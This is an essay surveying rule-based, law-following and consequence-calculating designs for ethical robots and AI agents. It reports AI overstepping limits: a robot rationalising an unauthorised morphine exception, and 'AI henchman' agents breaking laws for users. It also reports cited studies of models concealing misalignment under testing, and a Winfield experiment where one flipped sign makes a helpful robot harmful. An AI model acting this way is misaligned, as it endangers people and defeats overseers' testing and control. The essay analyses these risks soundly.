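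This is evidence that teaching a model how to think about a problem can work better than training it on the right answers. But both the constitution and the study concern chatbots and software agents, not robots. The study did not test physical judgments, such as the weight of a box or the position of a hand, and a model that has learned the reasons for a rule can still misjudge its physical surroundings.

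In the robot experiments, the "Good Person" text did best in normal mode because the model already had decent values and could fill in the details. When the researchers reversed those values, the text's score fell by more than 27 points, while the score for the long list of specific rules fell by less than seven. An institution that is unsure of its model's values therefore has reason to prefer specific rules.

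A robot can also use the reason for a rule to justify an exception that nobody authorised. Suppose a hospital explains that it limits morphine because overdoses kill and tired nurses make mistakes. A robot might conclude that the limit does not apply to it because it is not tired and the extra dose is small. The same sort of reasoning gives the right result with the sleeping tablet, because that rule is meant to help the patient sleep. The hospital should therefore explain most of its rules but make the morphine limit firm, and say in the constitution that only a doctor can make an exception.

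## The case for making AI obey the law

A language model can read a statute as easily as a hospital's morphine policy, so engineers could give a robot the law to follow. Several philosophers and lawyers argue that they should, because the law has a better claim to govern a machine than a moral theory, which people will dispute, or a company's policy, which the public had no part in writing. Their argument is about what the machine itself should refuse to do, whereas Asaro's argument for starting from law was mostly about who is responsible when a robot does harm.

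### Robots as neighbours

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had heard some two dozen experts at a workshop mostly agree that future robots must have the right values, and thought they were missing something. He argued that people who had to emigrate would look for a country with people they already liked, cheap goods, demand for their skills, and little risk of losing their lives or property. They would not choose by a country's answers to a survey of values.

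Hanson thought people should choose robots in the same way. While robots are roughly as capable as humans, people should want skilled, law-abiding trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be more like retirees abroad, who have little to sell and depend on the locals to respect what they own. Hanson expected this to go well if the robots used the same law among themselves as with people, presumably because they would then need that law too.

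A reader commenting on the post asked why engineers who could make robots value obeying the law should not also give them other good values. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argues that an AI that wanted people to have what they value would in principle be far better than one that wanted something else and traded with them. That seems right, but people can agree on a law without agreeing on what they value, and Hanson argued that such agreement is often enough.

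Retirees abroad also have to worry about who makes the law. Hanson accepted that immigrants to a democracy might vote to overturn the laws that the natives prosper under, and very capable robots, or the few people who owned them, could do something similar. Another reader warned that the shared law would need effective ways to stop anyone from centralising power.

### Rightful machines

In *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019), the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright reached a similar conclusion using Kant's distinction between duties of right and duties of virtue. The state may enforce duties of right, such as the duty not to steal, but nobody can enforce duties of virtue, because acting ethically means acting for the right reasons, and people cannot be forced to do that. Wright wants machines to fulfil duties of right rather than to be ethical.

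Duties of right concern only outward conduct. Someone who honours a contract only because they fear a lawsuit has still honoured it, so a programmer does not have to give the machine a good motive or settle whether it could have one. These duties also tend to be more precise than ethical ones. For example, a promise becomes a contract only if it meets public tests such as offer and acceptance. A rightful machine also leaves people alone as long as they respect each other's rights, while an ethical one might impose its designers' ideals on everyone it dealt with.

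Wright therefore gives little weight to the online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. Most would spare the young over the old, the rich over the poor and the fit over the overweight. Having these preferences gives nobody a right to impose them on the person who would die.

Duties of right can still conflict, although standard deontic logic rules out a duty both to do something and not to do it:

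$$\neg(O\,p \wedge O\,\neg p)$$

But a town can create such a conflict by accident. In an example Wright borrows, one traffic law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids them to stop in front of military bases, and an official then puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright reads the formula as a demand on lawmakers rather than a description of the law. Until a public authority resolves the conflict, nobody may justly enforce either duty. The authority must resolve it, but may do so either way. Wright leans towards a logic of belief revision, in which programmers openly rewrite the conflicting rules, rather than one that keeps both rules and ranks them elsewhere in the program.

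Wright's example of how the law might settle a trolley problem is less reassuring. Five people are illegally crossing a motorway, and a driverless car can either hit them or swerve and kill a motorcyclist. Wright expects manufacturers to make the car swerve if they must pay for every death regardless of fault, because one death costs less than five, and to make it drive on if they owe nothing to victims who were at fault. Wright accepts both results because both liability rules are legitimate. But these rules only set what the manufacturer owes for the deaths, so its choice of the cheaper option is an organisational policy influenced by the law.

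### An agent that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want AI agents to obey the law even when the benefit of breaking it outweighs the penalty. They compare two kinds of loyal agent: a law-following AI, which serves its user but refuses to break the law, and an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever this serves its user's interests.

A henchman may weigh the risk of punishment before it acts. Suppose an illegal act would earn its user $100,000, and the penalty is $1 million with a 5% chance of detection. The expected penalty is $50,000, which is less than the gain, so the henchman goes ahead. It will break more laws as it gets better at avoiding detection. A law-following agent would refuse whatever the chance of detection. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the henchman to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell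 Holmes, who cares about the law only for what it may do to him. They contrast this with what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, in which a person accepts the rules as a standard for their own conduct.

The proposal puts the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law first and, despite its name, does not demand perfect obedience to every rule. An agent might sometimes be allowed to do something it thinks may be illegal. When the law is unclear, it might predict how a court would rule, provided it does not count on bribing the judge or hiding the evidence.

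O'Keefe and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and they set robotics aside as a separate field where progress has been slower. But such agents can also control physical machines. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a team of AI henchmen kills a political candidate by hacking a self-driving campaign bus and steering it off a bridge. The case for refusing illegal orders applies just as well to an agent with a body, though a robot would find some of these orders harder to recognise. The crime is explicit in an order to forge a letter, while a robot told to carry a box may not know that the contents are stolen.

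### Duties without rights

AI agents currently have no legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making them "legal actors", so that the law would attribute their actions to them and impose duties on them. They would not have to be legal persons, who also have rights. Small children and people in a coma already have legal rights with few or no duties, but duties without rights are much rarer. The only precedent the researchers mention is slavery, which they reject as a model, and they wonder whether a society could in practice withhold rights from AI agents forever.

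Some critics object that an AI system is a tool, and that nobody blames the knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Developers and users would also remain responsible, because they would have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law.

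Intent is a harder problem, because many offences depend on what the offender knew or meant. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could treat an agent as knowing whatever somebody had typed into it, or could infer its aims from its instructions and written reasoning. They also suggest that lawmakers could drop the mental element for machines. An agent would then comply with the law on deceptive trading if it never made a false statement to obtain someone's property, regardless of what it "believed".

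Judging an agent only by its outward acts suits engineers because they can test for those acts. This approach works for false statements, which an agent hardly ever needs to make, but it works badly when the same act is usually innocent. Taking a suitcase off an airport carousel, for example, is theft only if the taker knows it belongs to someone else and means to keep it, and a luggage robot that could never take a suitcase would be useless. For such offences, it is better to follow the researchers' other suggestion and ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

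### Why punishment is not enough

Much of the law relies on fear of punishment, which a machine may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs medicine daily for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The prisoner is rude to a guard, so the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden for damages, and the state would probably pay.

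Now suppose the warden is an AI agent. The relevant statute allows suits only against a "person", and the agent is not one. The medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, and in this example the state has immunity. The prisoner, who has lost some of their sight, therefore has nobody to sue.

Lawmakers could close this gap by letting people sue the government for what its agents do, an option O'Keefe and colleagues also consider. But compensation would not restore the prisoner's sight, whereas a law-following warden would not have forged the note.

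A president who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. If these people were replaced by AI systems that would break the law on command, the president would no longer have to persuade anyone to cooperate.

O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want AI agents to be designed to obey the law. They point out that the law already treats companies this way. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, directors breach their duties if they deliberately have the company break the law, and courts can dissolve companies that persistently break it. For AI agents, they most favour a test that an agent must pass before it takes on a government role in which breaking the law would endanger life, liberty or the rule of law. They are less sure what to require of private companies.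 A modest option is to make developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so. Courts could also let people cancel contracts that an AI henchman had talked them into, and manufacturers could build chips that will not run uncertified agents.

An agent that refuses illegal orders offers little protection if the person giving the orders can decide what is illegal. American presidents have authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to reject a president's interpretation. Giving judges the last word is also risky, because one judge's ruling might change the conduct of every agent in the country overnight. The researchers suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such cases first.

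### Law as a coach

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey the wider field, which they call legal alignment, and describe three ways designers can use law. Designers can make a system comply with legal rules, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. They can take the methods judges use to interpret unclear rules and apply them to an AI's instructions. They can also copy legal structures, such as the rules on when an employee may delegate a task or must ask the employer for clarification.

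Kolt and colleagues use "AI systems" in a broad sense that is not limited to language models, so their survey can cover robots. Anyone who wants a machine to comply with legal rules has to make five decisions. The right-hand column applies them to a delivery robot:

| Decision | Options in the survey | For a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Where the system operates, or where its servers, developer, deployer or user are | Does it follow the law of the street it is on, or of its maker's home country? |
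| Areas of law | Private law, such as tort and property, or public law, such as criminal law | Must it avoid only crimes, or trespassing on lawns as well? |
| Interpretation | By the wording of a rule or by its purpose | Does a ban on vehicles in the park apply to it? |
| Assurance | A probability of compliance or a formal guarantee | Is it enough to give way to pedestrians 99.9% of the time? |
| Enforcement | Technical measures or legal sanctions | Does software block the robot at the park gate, or does its owner pay a fine? |

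On assurance, the hospital proofs aimed at a formal guarantee, while a robot with a constitution can offer only a probability.

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) criticises earlier writers for treating law as an umpire that penalises an AI system for doing wrong, and for neglecting its use as a coach. In Boeglin's example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a date that turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race. The best available room costs $1,000, but an equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper.

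The law can guide an AI's choices as well as penalise violations. If a user asks ChatGPT to book a hotel room, the law can help it choose between two rooms even when booking either would be legal. The law on agents and their principals implies that ChatGPT should serve the user and not pick the hotel that pays its developer a higher commission. Contract law can fill in incomplete instructions, for instance from past dealings and common commercial practice. Criminal law rules out blackmailing the hotelier for a discount, even if the user would not mind.

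This does not determine which room to book. If the user has never been to a motor race, ChatGPT can't tell from past bookings whether they want to see this one, and would do better to ask. Still, Boeglin's approach makes some use of the law even when nothing is forbidden, which is most of the time. Boeglin and O'Keefe both contributed to the survey by Kolt and colleagues, so the agreement among the three papers is less independent than it looks.

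### Who writes the rules

All three papers argue that law has a legitimacy that other rules for machines lack. Kolt and colleagues observe that most AI developers train their systems either to satisfy individual users or to comply with the company's own policies. Such a policy can read like a statute, but it differs in who made it, who can contest it and whose interest it serves.

In a democracy, elected representatives make the law, usually in public, and anyone affected can challenge it in court or campaign to change it. A company's employees write its policy, often in private, and an unhappy customer can complain or stop doing business with the company. A bystander who meets the company's robot in the street doesn't have that second option, because they were never a customer. Lawmakers are supposed to balance the interests of everyone concerned, while a company may write a rule to protect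 people, its reputation or its profits. The original constitution for Anthropic's Claude models drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the risk with Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 after Google had tuned it to show a range of people. Google said it had not intended this, but the episode added to a wider suspicion that AI companies were building their employees' political views into their systems. The researchers argue that people who dislike a law at least know where it came from and how to contest it, though they do not claim that following the law would make a system neutral.

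The contrast is weaker for an accountable organisation. A public hospital answers to regulators and courts for its morphine policy. That policy may be better than the law because the people who wrote it know the ward, and legislators could hardly set the right dose limit for every ward. The legitimacy argument supports putting law above policy when they conflict, as they did over Tesla's rolling stop, but not replacing policy with law.

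### Unjust laws

The law has sometimes required people to do terrible things. Under the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, officials could command ordinary citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery, and a robot that always obeyed the law would have helped.

Kolt and colleagues call law a "lower bound", a minimum that designers can add to. Designers can therefore make a robot refuse to do something bad that the law merely permits. If it is legal to evict a sick tenant in midwinter, a designer can still build a robot that won't carry out the furniture, and its refusal breaks no law. As Wright notes, most legal duties forbid actions rather than require them, so a robot can usually avoid doing wrong by doing nothing.

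Treating the law as a minimum standard doesn't help when the law itself requires a wrong, because a robot that refused would fall below the minimum. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that law-following agents would not be "angels" and that the law sometimes requires immoral acts. They also accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Campaigners helped end segregation laws by breaking them, and a machine that never broke a law could not have joined in. But it would be unwise to let companies choose which laws their robots may break for the greater good. A better compromise is to let a robot refuse to take part in a grave wrong that the law requires, but not let it do anything illegal to prevent one. The law could not define what counts as a grave wrong, so somebody would still have to.

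The legitimacy argument also assumes legitimate institutions, and Kolt and colleagues limit it to democracies under the rule of law. Training agents to follow the law would work just as well in a dictatorship. An agent trained to refuse a would-be dictator's illegal orders would also serve a dictator who had already changed the law.

### Where the law is silent

In many places, a passer-by has no legal duty to rescue a drowning child. Wright thinks a person should break a promise to meet someone for lunch to save the child, but classifies the rescue as an ethical duty and gives duties of right priority over ethical ones. A delivery robot with a contractual deadline would then seem to have a duty of right to keep going and only an ethical duty to stop.

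Few people would want that robot on their street. Kolt and colleagues avoid the problem by treating law as a minimum and expecting designers to combine it with other methods. But somebody then has to decide what to add, which reopens the dispute over moral theory and company policy that law was supposed to avoid, though for fewer cases. Legislators could narrow the dispute further by requiring robots to call for help when they detect someone in danger.

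### Whose law applies

Suppose a user in France asks an agent to write to a customer in Texas. A Californian company built the agent, which runs on servers in Ireland. The law of any of these four places might apply to the message. Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents could work out the right jurisdiction from location data, contracts and regularly updated databases of local law. They add that somebody must have the authority to decide which law applies, and that this could be legislators, courts, developers or users. A developer free to choose might well pick the most convenient law.

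It is easier to tell which country's law applies to a robot, because a robot that bumps into someone in Lyon has done so in France, wherever its servers are. The robot may still have to change its behaviour at a border. In Wright's example, a driverless car would kill different people on either side of a state line, which Wright considers acceptable as long as each state made its rule by due process.

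### Whether obedience lasts

Even a developer who wants a law-abiding agent may not get one. O'Keefe and colleagues say that current training methods frequently fail in leading models and give no strong guarantee for more advanced ones. Anthropic's tests on Claude showed that training on narrow cases may not carry over to others. For example, an agent trained to refuse to commit fraud might still agree to bribery.

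Testing before deployment would catch some failures, but Kolt and colleagues cite studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and sometimes concealed their misalignment. A henchman with that ability would obey the law during testing and could break it once deployed. Regulators would therefore need to keep checking agents after deployment, which O'Keefe and colleagues warn will be difficult and costly as the agents become better at deception.

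There are few figures on how often AI agents obey the law. Kolt and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, researchers measure how well AI systems perform legal tasks, not whether the systems obey the law while doing other work. More data exist for driverless cars, because simulator tests count how often a planning program obeys a given road sign.

The closest figures for language models are OpenAI's results, quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. The model refused between 85% and 99% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and complied with between 71% and 85% of the acceptable ones. These are rates of compliance with an organisational policy rather than with the law, because OpenAI decided which requests were acceptable.

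They also cite LegalBench, a 2023 set of legal reasoning tasks, on which GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time. Newer models are far more capable, but a higher score would not show that a model obeys the law. An AI henchman would need to do well on these tasks too, because it would have to know which laws it was breaking and what consequences its user might face.

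## Robots that predict consequences, compared with robots that follow rules

An AI henchman chooses actions by their expected results, and breaks the law whenever its user can expect to gain. Other machines also choose by expected results, but to benefit the people around them. For example, Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and two colleagues built a small robot that will move into a person's path, risking a collision, to stop them from falling into a hole.

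### A simulator inside the robot

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the central part of their design a consequence engine. It is a simulator with a model of the robot, of anyone nearby and of the surroundings. Every half second it goes through the same steps:

1. It takes the current positions and headings of the robot and the human from a tracking system.
2. It simulates each action open to the robot, together with the human's likely movements, for the next ten seconds.
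3. It scores the predicted danger to the robot and to the human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A slow collision scores 4.
4. It applies a fixed rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human.

Suppose that a robot and a human are both heading for a hole, and that the robot has four possible actions. Winfield and colleagues give these scores:

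| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in. |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in. |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human. |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in. |

If the human were not there, the robot would stand still or turn left. But the human's score depends on what the robot does, so the robot moves ahead and to the right, causing a minor collision to prevent a fall.

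*How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) also describes this action as the one with the lowest combined score. The totals are 10, 20, 8 and 10, so adding the scores gives the same answer as the rule. In other cases the two methods would disagree, so somebody has to decide which one the robot uses. For example, one action might score 0 for the robot and 4 for the human, and another 10 and 3. Adding the scores favours the first action, with a total of 4 against 13, while the rule favours the second, which destroys the robot to spare the human a single point.

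### One human in danger, then two

The researchers ran the trials with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A second e-puck played the human. It could not detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it steered away from obstacles. The simulator ran on a laptop, and the robot chose among about 30 actions instead of four.

On its own, the robot always avoided the hole on the way to its goal. With one "human" in the arena, the robot left its route and blocked the "human", making it turn aside. The robot succeeded in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not say how many runs there were. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had told the robot where the hole was and the "human" always turned away from obstacles.

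They then added a second "human", at the same distance from the hole as the other. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

| "Humans" rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

In the 14 failures, the robot had enough time to save one of the two. It set off towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned round and reached neither in time. Winfield called this dithering. The engine chooses again every half second without storing its last choice, so a tiny change in the predictions can send the robot back. In the successful runs, small differences in starting time and position broke the tie.

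*Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) considers having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, but dismisses this as "just as bad". That seems too harsh for this trial, since a robot that kept going would presumably have saved somebody in most of the 14 failures. It would do badly if the person it was heading for turned away from the hole unaided and the other did not. Committing to one rescue until that person is out of danger would avoid both problems.

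The researchers deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and not an engineering one. The trial therefore shows how a consequentialist robot behaves when its options score the same and it has no rule for choosing between them. Even an arbitrary rule, such as going to the person on the left, would help.

### The same scene with a rule

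Suppose a robot with the same four actions instead follows the rule "never collide with a person" and a rule against driving into holes. The first rule excludes going ahead right, because of the human, and the second excludes going ahead, because of the hole. The robot stands still and the human falls, although the robot has broken neither rule.

The obvious repair is a defeater. Let *F* mean that the human will fall unless the robot blocks the way, and *S* that the collision would be slow. The ban on colliding, *C*, then becomes

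$$\neg(F \wedge S) \to O(\neg C)$$

This is not enough, because it only lifts the ban. The robot may now collide with the human, but it may also go on standing still. The rule-writer has to add a duty:

$$F \wedge S \to O(\text{block the human's path})$$

With both rules, the robot moves ahead and to the right, as Winfield's does. Whoever wrote them had to foresee that a person might walk into a hole, that a robot could prevent this by getting in the way, and that a bump does less harm than a fall. These rules do not help a person who is about to step in front of a forklift truck. A broader rule about "serious harm" would cover the truck, but "serious" has an open texture, so it would be unclear whether the rule applied in some other cases.

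A consequence engine needs no new rule for the truck, as long as its simulator includes moving trucks and someone has scored the danger of being hit by one. But it scores a collision as 4 whoever the person is, even though a bump that would barely hurt a student could break an elderly patient's hip. Shouting a warning would probably be better than any of the four actions, but neither robot can shout unless its designer has included that as an option.

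### A difference of degree

The repaired rule-following robot has to predict whether the human will fall, so it now contains a simple consequence engine. Winfield's robot, in turn, contains what Winfield calls a "hard-wired ethical rule", which gives the human's safety priority over the robot's. The robot cannot revise that rule, even if following it leads to bad results.

Designers can translate many rules into calculations about predicted consequences. A prohibition works like a score so bad that nothing can outweigh it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, point out that a rule about reminding a patient to take medicine can be replaced by having the robot continue its reminders as long as the predicted benefit, or the harm of missing the dose, is above a threshold.

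They also turned Asimov's laws into rules for scoring a robot's options and tested them on Nao humanoid robots. The robot's own safety counted only if no human had given it an order and no human was in danger. When a "human" ordered the robot to a dangerous spot, its simulator could predict the danger, but the scoring ignored it. Every option scored the same, so the robot followed the order.

The two kinds of robot differ mainly in who makes the prediction and when. A rule-writer predicts in advance what will generally happen and has time to consult other people, while a consequence engine predicts what will happen to one person near one hole, in half a second, with nobody checking the prediction.

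### One changed line

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two Nao robots, one of which again played a human. The "human" walked towards one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot knew, and had five options: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either one. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, assuming that the "human" would follow its advice.

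For each action, the program measured the predicted final distance *d*, in metres, between each of them and the wrong button, and turned it into a score:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away scores almost 1. Let *q*ₕ be the human's score and *q*ᵣ the robot's. The researchers changed only the line that specified which score to maximise:

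| Version | Score to maximise | The human heads for the correct button | The human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | *q*ₕ | The robot does nothing. | The robot points to the correct one. |
| Competitive | *q*ᵣ | The robot takes the button and blocks the human. | The robot takes the correct button and lets the human go wrong. |
| Aggressive | −*q*ₕ | The robot points to the wrong one. | The robot does nothing. |

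Adding a minus sign was enough to make a helpful robot harmful. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that this is hardly surprising, because helping and harming need the same machinery. They worry about dishonest manufacturers, users who can adjust the ethical settings, and above all hackers. Encryption would help, but a determined hacker might steal the keys. An earlier version of their paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), still advocated ethical robots as long as legislation governed them. By 2018 they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

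They did not test a robot that follows institutional rules, but an attacker could corrupt one by changing its rules. Under the kindest code for the intensive care robots, R1 ought *not* to end its patient's life support. If the attacker deleted the negation sign, the code would require R1 to end it. If the robot had a constitution in plain language, the attacker would only have to edit a sentence.

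Tampering can affect a rule-based robot too, but a single change usually does narrower damage. Reversing R1's rule affects only its decisions about life support. Reversing the score in a consequence engine makes the robot search for the most harmful action in every situation, including situations the attacker never thought of. An attacker who changes individual rules has to foresee the situations where they will apply, just as the rules' author did. This advantage disappears if the attacker reaches the program that applies the rules and makes it treat every prohibition as an order. Both kinds of robot therefore need protection against tampering, but it matters more for the robot with a consequence engine because its conduct depends on a single line of code.

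### Who gets the blame

People may also react differently to the two kinds of robot. Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, had 30 students talk to Immanuel, a humanoid robot head that an experimenter secretly controlled. Immanuel described dilemmas that four robot "colleagues" had faced and what each of them did. The students then rated how much blame each colleague deserved. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median ratings were:

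| Dilemma | Choice classed as utilitarian | Blame | Choice classed as rule-based | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Lie to an elderly man so that he will exercise | 35 | Do not lie | 10 |
| Childcare | Allow a film that the child's parent has forbidden | 80 | Forbid it | 0 |
| Shopping | Give €10 that a cashier handed over by mistake to an orphanage | 70 | Return it | 0 |
| Coal mine | Divert a runaway train from four miners towards one | 30 | Do not divert it | 50 |
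| Total | | 215 | | 60 |

Wächter and Lindner concluded that designers of companion robots may do better with rules or values than with utilitarian calculation. But the childcare and shopping dilemmas account for 150 of the 155 points separating the totals, and they are the only dilemmas where the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The study gives no effect sizes.

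The results also depend heavily on which choices are labelled utilitarian or rule-based. A utilitarian who noticed that the cashier would have to make up the loss might well return the money, and Wächter and Lindner acknowledge that the net benefit of keeping it could be zero. If the code included a rule to help the majority in the mine, the rule-based total would fall from 60 to 40. The students clearly objected to robots that broke ordinary commitments for a small gain, but in the mine, 24 of the 30 wanted the robot to divert the train.

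Other experiments suggest that people do not want robots to stand by in an emergency. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found over three studies that people blame robots more for failing to act, and humans more for acting. Appearance mattered, since people judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz report similar judgements of robots in the United States and Japan.

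But people care about who caused an accident as well as how many victims a robot saves. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total and a web survey of about 19,000 people. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. When the victims were equally culpable, the preference reversed. A robot that only counted lives would miss this distinction, whether it predicted consequences or followed a rule.

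The best recent evidence on trust concerns AI systems that give moral advice, not robots that act. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian. They also expected AI to be utilitarian. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with the AI in future more than with a human adviser. The first study, with 1,008 participants after exclusions, had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium effect (0.3 in standardised units).

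Myers and Everett discuss predictability as one possible explanation. In earlier research they cite, people rated utilitarian decision-makers as less predictable and less moral than those who kept to rules, but the gap closed when the utilitarians seemed more predictable. In another experiment, people put more trust in someone who respected other people's wishes, even when this broke a moral norm, than in someone who followed rules whatever the harm. A robot that follows rules rigidly may therefore lose trust too. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similarly mixed result for chatbots that either accepted or refused a harmful trade-off, in which no single feature of the conversation guaranteed trust.

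### Information and computing time

A robot that must never collide with a person needs to detect people and stop. Winfield's robot also needs the location of the hole, everyone's speed and direction, and a model of how people behave. The experiments used crude models. The e-puck predicted that the human would continue in a straight line, and one version of the Nao robot inferred where the human was going from the direction the human's head was pointing. Refreshing the prediction every half second corrected small errors, but a robot would need a much better model to predict that a person will stop to answer a phone or run back for a child.

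Simulation also takes time. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 30 ten-second actions every half second. Looking two actions ahead would mean simulating 30 × 30 = 900 sequences of 20 seconds each. That would take half a minute, which is far too long when somebody is about to fall.

The Nao version of the engine saved time by simulating no more than five options, about once a second. Vanderelst and Winfield also considered stored associations between actions and outcomes, which are quicker to use than a simulation. But simulation can give the right answer in a situation the robot has never encountered, where stored associations may not help. Checking a short list of rules is quicker than either method, though a theorem prover can also take a long time to work through a whole hospital code.

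### Proof and unpleasant surprises

Engineers can prove some properties of a consequentialist robot. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine as a program that a model checker could explore, and placed the robot in a simulated grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human.

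One of the two simulated humans never fell, while the other fell about 72% of the time, although no rule ranked one above the other. The robot's first move took it towards its goal, and from there it could no longer reach the second human. Nobody chose this favouritism, which came from the layout of the grid. An institution that wrote the same sort of favouritism into a policy, such as "always save the left-hand person", would have to defend it.

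Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine's choices separately from the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. In all of them, the engine chose an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only if it predicted the same result for every other action. This proves that the engine chooses correctly given its predictions, but not that the predictions are correct. The researchers first had to make the robot more like a rule-follower, by converting the engine's numerical scores into logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and who suffered it. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that this conversion made the proof possible.

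Rules can also produce surprises, even when people have read and approved them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that had to respond to a fire at night. Turning on the lights scored −1 for the electricity, and getting everyone to safety scored +10. A consequentialist home would add the scores, get +9, and evacuate everyone. But the researchers had programmed this home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. People needed the lights to find their way out, and the program counted the lights as a bad effect, so the home did not evacuate anyone.

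The team had not foreseen this and at first could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher argue that stakeholder approval is not enough. They want engineers to check both that the program applies its ethical theory correctly and that it does the right thing in specific scenarios, such as a fire at any time of day. The smart home would fail the fire scenario even though it applies its theory correctly.

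### Sacrificing one person for many

Dennis and colleagues' version of the engine adds up the harm to all humans, so that as few people as possible are harmed. If each fall scores 10, an action that leaves one person in the hole scores 10 and one that leaves two people there scores 20. The engine picks the action with the lower score even if the robot has to push the one person in, because the sum counts a fall the same whether the robot pushed the person or failed to save them.

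If R1, the intensive care robot whose patient's organs could save five others, chose by predicted consequences, it would also weigh one life against five. A car in a trolley dilemma would make the same kind of comparison. A rule against ending life support protects the patient however many people are waiting for organs. This is a strong argument for rules in the hospital, because patients could hardly trust a ward where their safety depended on the length of the transplant list. The argument is weaker in the mine, where most of Wächter and Lindner's students wanted the robot to save the four. A designer can combine the approaches by forbidding some actions absolutely and scoring the rest, as Arkin did when he had his weapon apply prohibitions first and then calculate proportionality.

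### Explaining a choice afterwards

A rule-following robot can cite the rule it applied, and the body that issued the rule can answer for it. A consequence engine can also produce a record. Vanderelst and Winfield list accountability among their design's advantages because its separate ethical layer has access to all the data behind each decision. If somebody falls, investigators can find out whether the simulator predicted the wrong path or the scores were badly chosen. Vanderelst and Winfield also planned a module to explain the robot's choices to untrained users, but did not build it for their experiments. Winfield conceded in a Robohub article that the robot could not justify its decisions afterwards.

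Citing a rule does not always justify what a robot did. If someone fell into a hole, their family would not be satisfied to hear that the robot nearby was forbidden to touch people, but they would know which rule to challenge and whom to complain to. With a consequentialist robot, it is harder to find out who decided that a collision scores 4, unless an institution has approved the scores as openly as it would a policy. A hospital that used such a robot should approve its scores in this way.

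### Rules that consequences justify

A consequentialist's best reply is to accept most of these advantages and count them as good consequences. Rule consequentialists, including rule utilitarians, hold that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. On this view, a robot should follow a rule against colliding with people if robots that follow it do less harm overall than robots that calculate the consequences each time.

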